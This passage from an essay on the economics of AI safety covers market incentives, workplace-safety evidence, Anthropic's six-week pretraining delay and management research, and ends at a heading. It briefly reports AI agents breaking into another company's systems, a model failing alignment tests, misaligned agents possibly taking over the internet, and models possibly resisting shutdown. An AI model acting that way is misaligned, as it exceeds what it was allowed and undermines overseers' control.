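Most AI harms are far too small to bankrupt a leading developer, so the judgment-proof problem applies only to the worst ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1.3 trillion could probably pay for that, if only by selling itself, but a pandemic could cost many times more.

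This calculation includes only the company's financial incentives. People who run AI companies also have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as protecting their own lives.

### When customers pay for safety

Customers can give a developer a reason to invest in safety even without the threat of legal liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

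The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training for the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

Each company chooses what is most profitable for itself, knowing how the others will respond later. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Tsoy's formula for this relationship has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions.

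The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but they have only moved from one agency to another within the industry.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. Let m be the number of agencies, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how alike their services are. One agency's gain from cutting its own costs is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the industry's gain. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, this ratio is about 2.3. If β is also 1, each agency's chatbot gets about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

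Industry profit alone can't show that the chatbots are too safe, because it leaves out the customers. Tsoy also uses a broader measure that adds what customers gain from their purchases, and by that measure the same five agencies would invest slightly too little in safety. Even this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Competition can also reduce safety spending, because an agency that sells less has less to gain from making each sale safer.

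The provider earns money from safety only through access fees, which it negotiates after paying for the training, and each agency then keeps part of the benefit. In one version of the model, the agencies add training of their own, and general training transfers only moderately well to their work (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). If the agencies pay by subscription and split the gains equally with the provider, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all profit if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone and would benefit from training that the others had paid for.

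As long as the agencies make up for the provider's shortfall in training, the final chatbots are no less safe, but safety is more expensive because every agency pays to fix faults that the provider could have fixed once for all of them. The shortfall is more dangerous when the harm would fall on strangers, because the agencies have little reason to add the training that prevents it.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and studies common, less serious errors that more training data can reduce. His main version also assumes that the provider has no competitors, faces no liability and suffers no damage to its reputation. The model is therefore most useful for practices that customers can notice and value, such as reducing false or offensive answers. A developer that invests little in these practices may be failing to collect payment for a benefit its customers want.

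### Whether safer firms last longer

Theory can't settle whether safety pays on average, and frontier AI companies are too few and too young to provide useful statistics. Records on workplace safety go back much further. Mark Pagell and colleagues, in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (*Management Science*, 2020), followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that organisations with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive, and survived for less time, than those with unsafe ones. The benefit of being unsafe was greatest for organisations with the best prospects of survival.

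This counts against the claim that markets reward safety. When workers are injured, their employer loses their labour, pays higher insurance premiums and may struggle to replace them. Most victims of an AI accident would have a much weaker connection to the developer. If even the costs of workplace injuries don't make safety profitable, a developer has still less reason to expect a return from protecting people outside the firm.

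But Pagell and colleagues did not randomly assign workplaces to be safe or unsafe. Plenty of orders may both keep a factory open and cause more injuries, because workers rush to fill them. In that case, making the factory safer would not necessarily make it close sooner.

In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson came closer to testing cause and effect. California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival.

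Other studies report a large profit. The International Social Security Association asked roughly 300 companies in several countries to estimate what they spent on workplace safety and what they gained from it, and calculated a return of 2.2 euros for every euro spent. However, managers who believe in safety may be more likely to take part in such a survey and to credit safety spending with improvements that had other causes.

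Of the three studies, the inspection study provides the strongest evidence about what happens when a firm becomes safer. It suggests that firms can afford moderate improvements, but it doesn't show that those improvements are profitable. Inspectors required the improvements, so the study also can't show that firms would have made them voluntarily. Pagell and colleagues' result is still a good reason to doubt that the market will reliably drive out unsafe firms.

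### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced an unusually expensive safety measure. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full.

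He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, an American broadcaster, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic described other costs too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. Amodei referred to "costly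 delays" in launching models inside the company and to customers.

Press accounts of the essay give no price for any of this, but Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of the scale. thezvi puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the quarter before. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, delaying those models by six weeks would make revenue at any later date about 16% lower than without the delay. On third-quarter revenue, that is about $2.7 billion a quarter.

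The true loss is probably much smaller. Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models and use the chips for something else until January. The loss would be larger only if a rival used the six weeks to win customers who then stayed.

Some of the spending also benefits Anthropic directly by protecting its model weights. These are among its most valuable possessions, and a thief who copied them could compete with Anthropic without paying for the training. Even if the delay was as costly as Amodei suggested, Anthropic may have expected to recover part of the cost.

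Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause cost it very little.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already said on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The outside evaluators Anthropic has started to let in may be able to confirm the dates.

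### Why the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced that it would slow down for safety, putting the company's value more than $100 billion above Friday's figure. At least part of the rise has several better explanations than investors seeing a business case for slowing down.

If Tech Trenches is right about the prospectus, careful investors had known about the delay for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it, except for the details Amodei added.

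Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its stock indexes, which many funds copy. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before trading opened on Monday.

Other AI shares were recovering from a sell-off at the same time. Alphabet rose more than 7% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose almost 9%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Anthropic rose more than either, but it had also just fallen a long way. It listed at $83 on 19 November, reached $111.53 and then dropped below $83 the following week. On 3 December, it rose 10.2% to reach $123.20 without a comparable safety announcement, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend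 winning run to 6th day*.

Economists usually handle such problems with an event study. They use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, predict its move on the day of the news, and attribute the difference between the predicted and actual moves to the news. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, so there was too little data to estimate how they normally moved.

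Even if investors did react to the essay, their reaction would be hard to interpret. Amodei also called for laws that would slow every leading developer, and OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day. Investors may have liked the prospect of a less expensive race, or of rules that newer competitors would struggle to meet. Neither reason would show that a company profits by slowing down alone.

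A share price is also a poor guide to the worst risks. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider how likely that outcome is.

Better evidence will come more slowly. If Anthropic's next model arrives late, observers can judge what the delay cost by how many of its large customers leave for a rival with a newer model.

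### OpenAI's shelved model

Two months earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September 2026 and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

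OpenAI had already paid for the training, and it gave up sales of a model that was nearly ready. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision therefore probably left Anthropic ahead for several weeks during which OpenAI might have caught up.

OpenAI nevertheless had a stronger commercial reason to wait than Anthropic. Businesses give AI agents access to their files, accounts and customers. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is a faulty product, and the customer who bought it may be the first to suffer. OpenAI had also admitted in July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a second such incident would probably have hurt sales more than the first.

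The two cases are therefore weak evidence of which company cares more about safety. They show that a developer will sometimes accept a visible loss, and that such a loss is easier to justify when paying customers would be in danger.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that publicly argues that safety is good for business has to be more careful when it sells shares. Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. It also warned that it might not be able to insure against a catastrophe, because even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity.

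Anthropic presented safety as a financial risk. Tech Trenches quotes a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and says the company also expected that they might cost it revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) puts more emphasis on the benefits, arguing that responsible practices attract talented recruits and sometimes customers, and that other companies then copy them. But he also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

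In a prospectus, a company's lawyers list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus therefore shows that the company thought safety might cost it money, but not how much or how likely it thought this was.

The company also had a reason to make the cost look small. In thezvi's view, Anthropic played down both the dangers of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The six-week delay does not fit that interpretation well, though it is a much smaller step than the slowdown Amodei wants from everyone.

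The same document shows that Anthropic could afford the $50 million practice in the earlier example. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and the practice would take less than 0.04% of that. Not all of this money is spare, because Anthropic has promised much of its future income to suppliers of computing power. Still, a company in that position that declines such a practice does not lack the money, though it may have judged the return too low or failed to organise the work.

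## Looking for barriers that keep out any profitable practice

Firms also neglect profitable practices that have nothing to do with safety. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile for productivity produces about four times as much per worker as a plant at the 10th. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos et al., 2014) reports that the gap is still almost twofold after accounting for differences in machinery and other inputs. Part of the remaining gap comes from ordinary management, such as whether anyone tracks defects. An AI company that neglects a profitable safety practice may likewise be badly managed, in which case arguing with its managers about the importance of safety won't help much.

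### Scoring ordinary management

In the early 2000s the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began what became the World Management Survey. *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) reports that it now covers more than 13,000 firms in 35 countries. Interviewers telephone a plant's manager and score the plant from 1 to 5 on each of 18 practices, most of which concern monitoring work, setting targets, and hiring and promoting people. For performance tracking, a plant gets a 1 if it measures some things now and then, and a 5 if it measures continuously and shows all its staff the results. The plant's overall score is the average of the 18.

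The interviewers don't tell managers that they are being graded, because managers who knew might exaggerate. They ask open questions, such as how the manager monitors production, and press for examples. They also know nothing about the firm's results, so a good reputation can't sway them. An outsider could check a safety practice the same way. Almost any AI company will say yes if asked whether it tests its models before release, but one that rarely does will struggle to describe its last three tests.

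Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, scored management practices at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. About 2% of the variation in scores was between countries, 42% was between industries within a country, and 56% was between firms in the same industry and country. However, scores often differed when a different interviewer spoke to a second manager at the same firm, and this measurement error may account for about half of all the variation. The true differences between direct competitors are therefore probably smaller than the differences in their scores.

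A much larger American survey still found big differences in management practices. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants in each of two rounds. In 2010, 18% of plants used at least three-quarters of the structured practices on the list, while 27% used fewer than half. After the researchers allowed for error, about 40% of the variation was between plants in the same firm. If AI companies are similar, a safety practice found in one product team may be missing from another team in the same company.

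Management accounts for a modest but useful part of the productivity gap. In the 2007 study, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of management scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles of productivity was 32%, so management could account for 10% to 23% of it. In the American survey, the share is about 22% of the wider gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, roughly the same as for spending on research and development. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that management accounts for about a fifth of the productivity gap between other countries and the United States.

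These are correlations, and productive firms may simply have more money to spend on management. In the American survey, the link between management and productivity was stronger in industries that do a lot of research and patenting. This is mild evidence against the reasonable suspicion that factory routines would only hinder AI researchers, though all of the plants surveyed were manufacturers.

### Free advice for Indian textile mills

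To test whether better management causes better results, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms near Mumbai and compared them with plants that did not get it (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The project involved 28 plants in 17 firms in total, according to a 2018 summary by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues. Consultants from Accenture helped the plants monitor quality and stocks, set targets and appraise staff.

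Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as the mills improved quality and efficiency and held less stock. Within three years, the firms that got the advice had opened more plants. In their 2014 review, Bloom and colleagues estimated that profits rose by an average of $325,000 in the first year. The same consulting would have cost $200,000 at market prices, so a firm that had paid for it would have been $125,000 ahead after a year.

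The researchers concluded that the mills had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Competition had not driven out the badly run mills, apparently because the owners of better-run mills had too little time to manage larger businesses and so did not expand. Mills were also more willing to change when production was going badly.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisited the plants nine years after the trial. They had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, or about 7% of the remaining ones each year, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had reached other firms. Two of the most common explanations for dropped practices were that a manager had left and that directors lacked time. An AI company's testing routine might similarly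 disappear when the person who ran it leaves, so a check made two years ago may no longer be valid.

The trial is strong evidence that firms can overlook large profits, but its sample was small and its consultants were unusually good. The 2014 review also describes trials in much smaller businesses, with mixed results. In Ghana, for example, neither free advice nor cash grants raised tailors' profits. A frontier AI developer is very different from both a tailor and a textile mill, and it can hire any consultant it likes.

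### A better die for Pakistani footballs

Football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, use metal dies to cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. David Atkin and colleagues invented a die that got more pentagons out of each sheet, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. Almost all of the firms stood to gain from it, but after 15 months very few were using it (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

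The researchers suspected that the reason was how owners paid their workers. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece. The new die saved the owner's material but slowed the cutters, at least at first, so it threatened their earnings and gave them nothing in return. (This is an example of the multitask problem, in which rewarding an easily measured part of a job, here speed, draws effort away from the rest.) Some workers told the owner that the die was no good.

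In a second experiment, the researchers returned to the firms that had received the die. At a random group of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each if the workers could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The offer significantly increased adoption.

The payments were tiny compared with a firm's costs, so the die can't have had large hidden drawbacks for the firms that changed their minds. The experiment leaves some doubt about why the payments worked, because the workers demonstrated the die in front of the owner. The owner may have adopted it because the workers had stopped resisting it, or because the demonstration had just shown that it worked.

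An outsider would have seen correctly that the owners lacked information, but this was partly because the people they relied on for advice had a reason to mislead them. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose executives hear about the cost of a safety test only from the team whose launch it would delay. This is an inference from football makers, and it may apply less to AI engineers, who often own shares in their company and so have more to gain from its success than a cutter does.

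### Energy savings that American factories turned down

Soren Anderson and Richard Newell (2004), in *Information Programs for Technology Adoption*, studied a US government programme that sent engineers into small and medium-sized factories to give free advice on saving energy. Each factory received a list of recommended projects with estimated costs and savings. The factories carried out about half of the projects, which suggests that lack of information was not the only barrier.

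The firms preferred projects with a short payback period, which is the time until the savings cover the initial cost. Their choices implied a hurdle rate (the lowest yearly return they would accept) of 50% to 100%, equivalent to a payback period of one to two years for a long-lasting project. At a rate of 75%, a firm values a dollar saved in five years at 6 cents today, compared with 62 cents at a rate of 10%.

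The factories were also 40% more responsive to a project's initial cost than to its yearly savings, although cutting the cost by a tenth shortens the payback about as much as raising the savings by a tenth. Managers may have found it hard to get spending approved, or they may have trusted the price of a new boiler more than the engineers' forecast of its savings. The forecasts may well have been too optimistic, since a visiting engineer can easily miss the cost of stopping a production line. The study therefore can't show that the rejected half of the projects would have been profitable.

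Frontier developers may be more patient than a small factory, since they commit billions of dollars to data centres that will take years to pay off. An observer could compare the payback a company demands from a safety project with what it accepts for a data centre. If the company demands a much faster payback from the safety project, something other than impatience would have to explain the difference.

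### Four failures, in order

Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson, in *What Do Managers Do?* (2013), sort the reasons why a firm lags behind its competitors into four failures:

1. Managers do not see that there is a problem.
2. They see the problem but do not know the remedy.
3. They know the remedy but have no motive to apply it.
4. They are trying to apply it but cannot get the organisation to act.

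It makes sense to check them in this order because a manager who has not noticed a problem can't have looked for a remedy, let alone failed to carry one out.

Managers often fail to see problems in their own practices. Raffaella Sadun, who co-leads the World Management Survey, writes in ProMarket that when interviewers asked managers to rate their own practices out of 10, most chose 8, and the ratings were typically unrelated to the survey's scores. Anthropic may have missed a problem in a similar way when it was late to search its test transcripts, which already held evidence of break-ins.

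To know the remedy, a firm often needs people who have used it before. The American survey compared counties that won a large new plant, usually a multinational's, with counties that narrowly lost one. Management improved at existing plants in the winning counties, but only in industries that often exchanged managers with the new plant's industry. If the remedy had been easy to copy from a manual, this exchange of managers would have mattered less.

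The Pakistani cutters knew how to use the die, or could have learnt, but had no motive to do so. Managers can lack a motive too. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that managers have to put in more effort to introduce better practices, while shareholders get much of the gain.

The last failure is the hardest to recognise, because everyone in charge may sincerely support the practice. Sadun gives the example of General Motors, which tried to adopt lean production, a method in which workers continually look for ways to cut waste. The company did not fully succeed, which Susan Helper and Henderson attribute to a lack of trust. Workers suspected that if they made the factory more productive, the company would lay some of them off.

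### Promises that no contract can enforce

General Motors needed its workers to believe that they would share in the gains, a promise it could hardly have written into a contract in enough detail for a court to enforce. Economists call an arrangement that rests on such promises a relational contract. Both sides keep their promises because the relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking their word.

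Suppose an AI company tells its engineers that anyone may stop a launch over a safety concern without harming their career. No lawyer could list every good reason for stopping a launch in advance, so the engineers have to trust the company. Let G be what the company would gain once by breaking the promise, v the yearly value of the trust it would lose, and r its discount rate. If the trust would otherwise last indefinitely, the company keeps its promise when

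G < v / r.

If a company could save a launch worth $20 million by overruling and sidelining an engineer, but would lose trust worth $3 million a year, its choice depends on its discount rate. At 10%, the trust is worth $30 million in total, so the company keeps its word. At 20%, the trust is worth only $15 million, so the company breaks its promise. Engineers who expect it to do so will keep quiet from the start. The rule then fails before the company has punished anyone, and an outsider who looks for broken promises will find none.

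Gibbons and Henderson add that people must understand what the promise means. Toyota lets assembly workers pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. A rival can install the same cord in a week, but its workers must still learn which faults justify pulling it, and whether the manager who thanks them today will blame them when production is behind schedule. They learn this mostly by watching what happens to colleagues. Similarly, engineers at an AI company may wonder whether "a safety concern" covers a test result that nobody can explain.

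For an AI company, this suggests looking for past cases. If staff can name a colleague who delayed a launch and was later promoted, they have a reason to believe the policy. If nobody can remember anyone using it, either staff have had no reason to use it or they are afraid to.

### Practices that pay only together

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why factories often changed many things at once. Practices are complementary if adopting one raises the gain from adopting another. Flexible machines, for instance, are worth more to a firm that also makes a wider range of products and keeps smaller stocks.

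The developer that promised outside testers four weeks with each model might also need engineers who are free to fix what the testers find. The figures in this invented example are the company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| | No engineers set aside for fixes | Engineers set aside for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside testing** | 0 | −3 |
| **Outside testing** | −4 | +5 |

Testing alone loses $4 million, because the company pays for a list of faults that nobody has time to fix. Employing the engineers alone loses $3 million, because they have too few faults to work on. Together, the two practices earn $5 million. A company that already has the engineers therefore gains $8 million by adding testing, going from a $3 million loss to a $5 million profit.

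A careful company could try each practice separately, find that each loses money, and reject both. It could also fail to adopt them if different managers control the two budgets. Neither practice is profitable without the other, so someone with authority over both would have to make the change.

The management surveys provide at best suggestive evidence that practices are complementary. The 2014 review reports a hint that productivity rises faster at the very top of the management scale, above a score of about 4.2, as one would expect if practices reinforce one another. But the best-managed firms may have other advantages. The Indian consultants introduced many practices at once, so their success doesn't show which ones would have been profitable on their own.

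The idea is also easy to abuse, because an advocate of a failed practice can always claim that another practice was missing. A company can guard against this by naming that other practice before the trial and testing the two together.

### Whether firms really leave money on the table

Many economists distrust claims that firms ignore easy profits. If a practice looks profitable and no firm uses it, they suspect that whoever estimated the profit left something out.

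One version of this argument, which the 2014 review calls the "design" view, is that a practice that looks bad may suit a particular firm. For example, promoting people by length of service seems wasteful, but it stops staff from spending time flattering whoever writes their appraisals. Some evidence supports this view. In a study of 4,721 projects in the Nigerian civil service, organisations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects, possibly because close monitoring undermined officials' own motivation. Similarly, a safety practice that works at one AI company might backfire at another if researchers who used to report problems freely began to hide them from a new monitoring team.

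The Indian trial counts against the design view as a general explanation. If low scores had suited the mills, raising them should have reduced profits, but profits rose. But three other objections remain for any single firm.

**Hidden costs.** The $200,000 price of the consulting in India did not include the time of the mills' directors, and a shortage of that time was later a common reason mills dropped practices. When only a few people at a firm can make important decisions, their time may be its scarcest resource. At an AI company, a practice that needs two hours a week from the chief scientist might be a greater burden than one that needs ten junior engineers.

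Risk can deter a firm from a practice that is profitable on average. Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model might earn the firm $4 million nine times out of ten and lead to a leak that costs it $30 million the tenth time. The average gain is $0.6 million, but a cautious manager could reasonably refuse.

**The value of waiting.** A practice can be profitable today and still be more profitable next year, if its price is falling. Suppose that a monitoring system costs $12 million now and will cost $6 million in a year, and that either version would be useful until four years from now. Each year of use is worth $5 million to the company and another $4 million to people outside it. Ignoring discounting, the sums in millions of dollars are:

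| | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 12 | 6 |
| Benefit to the company | 20 | 15 |
| Company's net gain | 8 | 9 |
| Benefit to other people | 16 | 12 |
| Everyone's net gain | 24 | 21 |

The company does better by waiting, because it saves $6 million and loses only $5 million of benefit. But waiting leaves other people worse off, by enough that everyone together would do better if the company adopted the practice now.

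Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, because a firm can't recover what it paid for a system that turns out to be useless. Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf argued in 1993 that this could explain why households demand such high returns from energy-saving investments. The argument may apply fairly strongly to AI safety methods, because they change quickly. A tool built to monitor this year's models could be obsolete by the next generation. But some methods improve only if companies use them and learn from the results, and if every developer waits for others to do this, the price may not fall.

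Given these objections, we can't safely assume that every unused practice is a mistake. The objections can also be tested, and "hidden costs" don't explain why a practice goes unused unless those costs are specified.

### Telling the explanations apart in an AI company

Different barriers leave different evidence. The table applies the explanations above to a developer that has not adopted a practice with an apparent business case.

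| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers do not see the problem | They rate their testing highly, but outsiders quickly find serious faults | They have had reports of the faults for months |
| They do not know the remedy | They have a budget for the work but no workable plan, and progress starts when they hire someone who has done it before | The company already uses the practice on another product |
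| They lack a motive | The teams that would do the work lose by it, and a small reward changes their behaviour | They still resist after the company has made up their losses |
| The organisation cannot act | Leaders have ordered and funded the practice, but only some teams follow it | Leaders have never asked for it |
| Another practice is missing | The practice fails alone but succeeds in a joint trial | The joint trial fails too |
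| Hidden costs or risk | The company can name the cost, and the practice loses money once a trial includes it | The supposed cost does not appear in the trial |
| Waiting for a cheaper method | Written plans give a price or date for adoption, and the company keeps to them | The price has fallen and the company is still waiting |

None of the studies above covers a frontier developer, so applying these tests to AI is an inference. The order of the four failures probably carries over best, because it depends more on logic than on the industry. The numbers carry over worst, and a study of weaving mills gives no reason to expect that AI companies will drop half their safety practices within nine years.

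In all three studies, the firm itself would have received the savings, so the studies can't explain why a developer neglects a practice that mostly benefits other people.

Asking managers what holds them back is cheaper than running a trial but less reliable. In the Stanford HAI survey, business leaders most often blamed gaps in knowledge and training, which fits the Indian result. But the Pakistani owners might have said the same, and Sadun's findings suggest that managers are poor judges of their own practices.

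A large developer could learn more by running an experiment on its own product teams. Suppose 40 teams were due to start using a new safety test. The company could give all of them instructions and give a random 20 an engineer to help run the test. It could also promise a random half of the teams with an engineer, and a random half of those without, that time spent on the test would not count against their launch targets. More testing among teams with an engineer would suggest that teams lacked skill or staff, while more testing among teams with the promise would suggest that they lacked motivation. If only the teams with both did more testing, that would suggest teams needed both kinds of help, and trying either one alone would have made it look useless.

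## Looking for reasons why safety loses to speed inside the firm

Promising a team that testing time won't count against its launch targets helps only if that time would otherwise count. A firm can know how to carry out a safety practice, have the money for it and stand to profit from it, yet still neglect it because the employees who want it keep losing to colleagues with deadlines. Other long-term work can lose in the same way, but safety work has the added disadvantage that its successes are hard to see, since they consist of harm that didn't happen.

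### Credit for accidents that did not happen

Suppose a safety team halves the yearly chance of a serious incident, from 10% to 5%, and three years pass without one. The chance of this was 86% with the team's work and would have been 73% without it. An executive who began by thinking the team was equally likely to be effective or useless should now think there is a 54% chance that it is effective. After paying the team for three years, the executive has almost no evidence that it works, while the product team can point to its revenue every quarter.

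An incident would be nearly as hard to interpret, because even an effective team had a 14% chance of at least one in three years. Its critics would probably still treat the incident as proof of failure.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) report in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety. Serious accidents are also so infrequent that managers struggle to quantify the benefit of preventing them, or to justify the spending to investors. An accident can immediately convince a company that the spending is justified. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, spent $4 million on safety at a single plant in 1988, after three fatal accidents there in 17 years.

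Safety staff can more easily show that their work is effective when faults are frequent. A team that cuts successful hijackings of a company's AI agents from 40 a month to 10 can show its manager the drop on a graph. The company may then start to judge all its safety work by the part whose results can be measured this way.

### What a bonus does to testing

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to know when an employer does better by paying a fixed wage, even if it can measure part of the job well.

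In their model, an employee will do a certain amount of work for a salary and doesn't mind how they divide it between tasks. Take an engineer who has ten units of effort to divide between shipping, which her company can measure, and testing, which it can't. Suppose her work is worth, in thousands of dollars, the units of effort she puts into shipping multiplied by the units she puts into testing.

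| How the company pays her | Shipping | Testing | Value of her work ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only, with instructions to split her time evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary plus a bonus for shipping, if she also cares about testing | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Salary plus a bonus for shipping, if she cares only about pay | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a salary alone, she gains nothing by favouring either task, so she follows instructions. Once the company adds a bonus, every unit of work she moves from testing to shipping raises her pay and has no downside for her. In the strict version of the model, even a tiny bonus makes her move all ten units. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 12 units instead of ten, but the company would still get nothing, because its return is the 12 units of shipping multiplied by zero units of testing.

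This result depends on the assumption that untested work is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same assumption about the unmeasured task when they show that a fixed wage is best. Suppose instead that each unit of shipping is worth $3,000 untested, plus $1,000 for every unit of testing. The best split between shipping and testing is now worth $42,000, and an engineer who only ships produces $30,000. If a bonus made her ship 15 units without testing, she would produce $45,000, and the company might make more money, depending on how much the bonus cost. So a company can have a good commercial reason to reward speed, especially if untested products mostly harm people who aren't its customers.

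For less extreme cases, the model gives a formula for the best bonus. If the engineer doesn't mind uncertain pay, the company should pay her, for each unit of shipping,

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of shipping, B₂ is the value of one more unit of testing, and d is the amount of testing she drops for each extra unit that she ships. If B₁ is $5,000, B₂ is $8,000 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is $1,000, well below the $5,000 that shipping seems to be worth. If d rises to 0.7, the answer is minus $600, so the company shouldn't reward shipping at all.

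Dividing the work between two people can solve the problem. Two salaried engineers who each split their time evenly would together supply ten units of shipping and ten of testing, worth $100,000 by the original rule. If one only ships, and works 12 units for a bonus, while the other only tests for a salary, their work is worth $120,000 before the company pays the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that an employer should give the hardest tasks to measure to one person and the easiest to another. They also find that each task should have a single owner, which is a reason to be wary of a company where safety is "everyone's responsibility".

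But some care can't be handed to a separate team. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. If the engineer on a bonus writes careless code and wastes three of the tester's ten units, the value of the pair's work falls to $84,000, less than they produced on salaries. The arithmetic also assumes that the company acts on whatever the tester finds, which it may not do if the testing team can't stop a launch.

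Rules can replace bonuses where performance is hard to measure. A company may be unable to tell how carefully its staff test a model, but it can forbid them to release the model before four weeks of testing are over. This protects the time for testing, though the company still can't be sure that the testers use it well.

Many AI engineers also own shares in their employer, so they gain from anything that raises the firm's value, not just from launches. But one engineer's testing affects the share price so little that a promotion for shipping on time may matter more to her.

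### How firms get stuck repairing things

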